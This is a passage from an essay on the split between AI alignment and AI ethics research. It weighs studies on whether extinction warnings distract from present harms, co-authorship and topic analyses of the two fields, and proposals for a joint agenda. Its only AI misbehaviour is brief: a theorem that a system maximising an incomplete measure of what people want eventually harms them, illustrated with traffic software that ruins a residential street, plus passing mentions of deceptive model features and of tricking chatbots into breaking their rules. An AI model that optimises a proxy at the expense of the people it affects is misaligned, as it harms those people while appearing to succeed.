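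Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand how this culture joins moral convictions to factual claims before they can evaluate the claims. That is reasonable, but a description of how people came to believe something can't show that they are wrong. The AI ethics community has its own conferences and vocabulary too, and nobody has studied it in comparable detail.

Some critics would rather not share the word "safety". In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Brian Chen (2023), who later wrote with Metcalf about sociotechnical policy, compares politicians who wanted to unite both communities under that name to the Truman administration, which promised Americans safety from "lawless violence" in order to protect Black people from mobs. In the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account, this made state violence seem legitimate as long as officials followed procedure, and reformers ended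 up improving how police and prisons operated. Chen fears that critics of AI will similarly spend their time on audits and risk assessments, with no way to challenge companies' collection of data or their power over workers. A government could audit entire sociotechnical systems without answering this objection.

Researchers worried about extinction have replied in two ways. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that concern about one danger from AI generally doesn't displace concern about another. *Big bang, low bar* answers a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday". It cites the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This principle applies whatever the unit of analysis, whether one runaway machine, a network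 of automated firms or a reactor.

### Does extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics of the alignment community often argue that attention, talent and money are limited, so whatever goes to speculative catastrophes can't go to helping people AI is harming now. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the part of this claim about public attention. In three experiments between February and June 2024, they surveyed 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about immediate harms such as bias, or five about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

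Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, these readers also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points, whereas the distraction claim implies that they should have become less worried about such harms. The effect on immediate harms was smaller in the third experiment and no longer significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

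One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after the same correction. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop, and every group in it still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

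These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias or job losses. But they didn't test the effect of years of news coverage, and their participants weren't dividing a budget. A foundation that spends more of its £10 million on one project has less for others, though the publicity might also lead it to spend more on AI overall. To find out which happens, researchers would need records of grants, hiring and government time from before and after concern about extinction grew. Lazar and Nelson's observation about company teams is a reason to look for a shift in resources, but it can't show that one team lost money because the other gained it.

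### Who writes with whom

The communities could also be separate because their members rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to narrow 102,329 papers to 6,442 about safety or ethics. They then mapped co-authorship among researchers with more than one paper and found that 83.1% of these collaborations were within a single camp.

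This total is higher than the figure for either camp, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because a collaboration between the camps counts against both of them but appears only once in the total. For each such collaboration, there were about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics:

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%

Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of the authors in their network as "mixed" because those authors' papers contained terms from both lists. The sum allows for only two groups, so the headline figure makes the two camps look more distinct than they are.

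The method also makes some agreement between co-authors inevitable. Suppose two people write a paper about tricking chatbots into breaking their rules. The paper connects them in the network and moves both their scores towards safety, which makes them more likely to be placed in the same camp. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks whose author labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling removes both this effect and any real preference for one's own camp, so the comparison can't separate the two.

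They report the results of shuffling for their other measures, and the differences are modest. Two authors are one step apart if they have written a paper together, two steps apart if they share a co-author, and so on.

| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from different camps connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest paths between camps that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
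| Shortest paths between camps that pass through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

Crossing between the camps is somewhat harder than chance would predict. But a few prolific authors would carry most of the connections even without the camps, because they have co-authors throughout the network. Roytburg and Miller call the links between the camps fragile because paths through the top 1% vanish when the 100 best-connected authors are removed, but those paths also vanish in the shuffled networks.

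Within five steps, 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers are connected, compared with 16.9% of pairs from different camps and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. So an ethics researcher is, on average, slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Part of the apparent gap between the communities may just be that ethics researchers work in smaller or more scattered groups.

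Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between AI safety and AI ethics are more social and institutional than intellectual. Their data can't test that, because the keywords used to classify papers can reflect the unit a paper studies as well as the community it comes from. The safety list includes "agentic AI", "loss of control" and "multipolar dynamics", while the ethics list includes "sociotechnical perspective". If an alignment researcher wrote about loss of control from a sociotechnical perspective, the paper would count as mixed even if nobody from the ethics community had read it.

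### What the papers argue about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted papers by source instead of vocabulary. They took 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and a similar conference, AIES, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Sorting this way makes it possible to compare what the two communities study, and on the whole they study different things. The ethics papers mainly concern the social effects of AI in use, and the safety papers the abilities and faults of models and algorithms. Even when both write about agents, ethics researchers tend to ask how agents harm the people who interact with them, while safety researchers ask what agents do by themselves or to one another.

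Studying different subjects need not cause a quarrel, and most of the papers contain none. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to grade each paper on how far it engaged with the other community and how far it combined the two communities' ideas. The model classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Only 32 papers attacked the other side's position, and ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do so. 59 papers tried to connect the two sides, and 72 discussed both sets of concerns without relating them much.

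The 32 hostile papers offer a rough test of the unit explanation. If the unit were the main issue, they should mostly argue about what to test. Twelve of them, more than a third, discussed how to learn a reward from human preferences, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. These twelve often objected that people's values conflict, so no single target can represent them all. None of the 32 dealt with protecting models against attacks, the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers.

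Evaluation, where the unit matters most, provoked less hostility. Safety tests came up in about a third of the hostile papers, but in two thirds of those that put the two communities' concerns side by side. Only six of the 163 papers that engaged with the other field addressed whether safe individual systems add up to a safe collective, which is a direct question about the unit. Researchers in the two fields therefore argue with each other more about whose values an AI should serve than about what a study should include. These questions can overlap, since a designer who leaves the people a system affects out of the analysis is unlikely to ask what they value.

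The numbers are small, and the study left out social media and forums, where much of the quarrel takes place. The grades are also uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the language model and the researchers at first scored only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their grades, so the revised grades aren't fully independent of the model's.

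### Where camp and unit come apart

If the unit of analysis caused the quarrel, safety and ethics researchers who share a unit should mostly get along, and researchers within either community who use different units should quarrel. The research described so far includes enough people whose unit is unusual for their community to test this.

| Unit | Example from the alignment community | Example from the AI ethics community |
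|---|---|---|
| Model | Features linked to a deceptive character | Early fairness metrics; tests of face analysis |
| Interaction | Assistance games | Nurses adapting their work to a sepsis alarm |
| Sociotechnical system | Critch's robust processes; gradual disempowerment | "Stochastic Parrots" |

The table omits the agent because for a long time it was largely the alignment community's unit. Both communities use the other units, so they can't define either community.

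A difference in units can cause real disagreement without creating two hostile communities, and Critch is the most useful example. Critch feared extinction but, like many ethics researchers, blamed an economic arrangement more than any one machine. Critch then argued mostly with other alignment researchers such as Christiano, and neither Critch nor Christiano accused the other of serving the companies or ignoring victims. Fairness researchers had a similar dispute when Selbst and colleagues criticised work on classifiers, and both sides continued to publish at FAccT.

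*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll et al.) is the opposite case, because it studies whole systems, as Critch does, but sets aside risks from future AI. If the unit of analysis determined which risks researchers worried about, Kroll and colleagues should have been interested in Critch's production web.

### The rival explanations

The kind of evidence may matter more to the quarrel than time horizon, which is the usual explanation. An auditor can count the people a hiring program has wrongly rejected, but nobody can count the victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, even if it is due next year. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces alignment research to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's warnings about future machines, and says that AI ethics gained momentum when systems already in use began to cause visible harm. That gap in time has since narrowed. Participants at a workshop in Stanford in November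 2023 noted that faster progress had turned the alignment community's attention to risks in the next five to ten years. If distance in time were the main problem, the quarrel should have eased, yet Kroll and colleagues' objections date from 2026.

Moral priorities can divide people who agree on everything else. Suppose two researchers study the same AI system and both accept that it has a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone:

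0.001 × 8 billion people = 8 million expected deaths

One researcher concludes that preventing this should come before almost anything else. The other thinks a government's first duty is to people it is already wronging, such as those its police arrest because of faulty face recognition. A better choice of unit wouldn't settle their disagreement, because both have the same information about the same system. Mitchell's remark about privilege was an objection of this sort.

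The role of funding is harder to assess. The communities depend partly on different donors, and a group that sees £100 million go to its rivals has a reason to resent them, whatever either studies. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) accepts that money and competition contribute to the divide but calls it simplistic to blame them alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh go further, saying that community differences and the politics of funding may be the main drivers of open hostility, though they didn't measure either. The alignment community outlasted the FTX Future Fund, which might count against a simple funding explanation, but it had other donors, so its survival shows only that it didn't depend on that fund.

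Differences in training and publication venues may explain why the two communities so rarely engage with each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem outside universities, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths. Ethics researchers meanwhile published at conferences such as FAccT. The two groups seldom review each other's work, so each can keep using assumptions the other would question.

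Training also complicates the case for the unit of analysis as a cause of the quarrel, because it influences which unit a researcher chooses. A computer scientist who can build benchmarks will probably test a model, and a sociologist who can do fieldwork will probably study a hospital. In that case, the unit is one of the ways a difference in training leads to disagreement, and counting it as a separate cause would overstate its importance. Funding can also influence the choice of unit if a donor prefers projects that produce a number within a year.

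Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. A study could start by labelling each paper's unit of analysis and research community separately, then checking whether alignment researchers who study institutions are more likely to cite ethics researchers who study institutions or alignment researchers who study network weights. For now, the cases suggest that the unit explains a good deal about which tests and remedies each side trusts, but much less about which harms they put first. It doesn't explain the hostility, since people in the same community disagree about units without hostility.

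### Attempts at a joint agenda

The Stanford workshop was an early attempt to bring the two communities together. Lazar, one of the organisers, opened it by calling for deep technical work combined with an equally good understanding of incentives and power. A talk by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had helped create assistance games, showed how closely the two can fit together. He presented a result, proved with Simon Zhuang, about a machine that maximises an incomplete measure of what someone wants. Under mild assumptions, if the machine keeps maximising for long enough, the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad for that person, because the machine keeps sacrificing whatever the measure omits.

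In its original form, the proof concerns one person with several wishes. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that it works equally well for several people with one wish each. Suppose a city's traffic software counts only the time drivers save. Each lorry it sends down a quiet street is worth 1 to the drivers and costs the residents 3. After 100 lorries:

the software's score = 100 × 1 = 100

the total for everyone = 100 × 1 − 100 × 3 = −200

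The residents are worse off than if nobody had installed the software. A theorem from the alignment community thus supports what ethics researchers had long said, that designers should include the people a system affects. Members of the audience questioned how well the theorem applies to real systems, since its proof assumes that the wishes are independent. If most residents also drove, for example, the software would be less likely to ruin their street.

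Other speakers described ways to include more people in training a model. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented a project in which a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a language model to follow. The model trained on these principles performed as well as one trained on the company's own and was slightly less biased on a standard test. Researchers at Google DeepMind had held focus groups with women and members of three ethnic minorities, and the groups' rules differed in important ways from those that developers had written. Valenzuela and Harding report that the audience's doubts were mainly political. Audience members asked whether keeping only widely supported principles favours majorities, and whether a private company should run a democratic process.

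*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) developed out of similar conversations, mostly at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley. One contributor, Victoria Krakovna, works at the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. The agenda covers governing AI, understanding how AI systems behave, and improving their effects on society. Its proposals include studying accidents in their social context, deciding who is legally liable for harm, examining the reward models used in training, and finding out which kinds of public deliberation produce lasting agreement.

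The agenda shows that people with different priorities can agree on a list of useful projects. But Curtis and colleagues started from the alignment side and asked how existing safety research could take account of social context. They also left out ideas that didn't require new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured. That makes sense for a research agenda, but a critic like Chen would probably consider those ideas the most important.

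In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini try to remove the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics by definition. They propose that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They compare this with two narrower definitions. Limiting AI safety to catastrophes would exclude work on bias and privacy, and treating it as a branch of safety engineering would exclude much of Bostrom's theory, which doesn't use engineers' methods. Their own definition covers all of this work, and they think it better explains what existing safety projects have in common. They also think it would do more to reduce harm, because the name of a field affects who gets grants and whom governments ask for advice.

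This definition doesn't specify a unit of analysis, so it covers research on a network's weights as well as research on a hospital's budget. But it provides no basis for dividing money between them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each project on its merits, but this is difficult if people disagree about what makes a project worthwhile.

A broad definition may also make "safe" less precise. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the traditional meaning in safety science, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the word has spread to systemic injustice and human extinction, as well as to milder harms to mental wellbeing. They see both benefits and costs and don't say which are greater. The wider meaning is probably harder to apply, because engineers in established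 industries have standards for how often a brake may fail, but nobody has agreed on an acceptable rate of injustice. It also still leaves out some concerns. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm, and those questions are central to what Lazar and Chen want people to study.

In 2025, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed peer-reviewed safety research and connected it with older work in safety engineering. In their 2026 paper, they avoid the argument over definitions and recommend starting from problems that the two communities already share, without requiring them to merge or agree about philosophy. They suggest, among other things, studying how each side's safeguards affect the other's goals. They cite a finding that methods for making language models produce less toxic text can also bias the models against marginalised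 groups. Two teams could test the same model, and the one that measured only toxicity would report an improvement, while the one that measured only bias might not know what had caused the damage.
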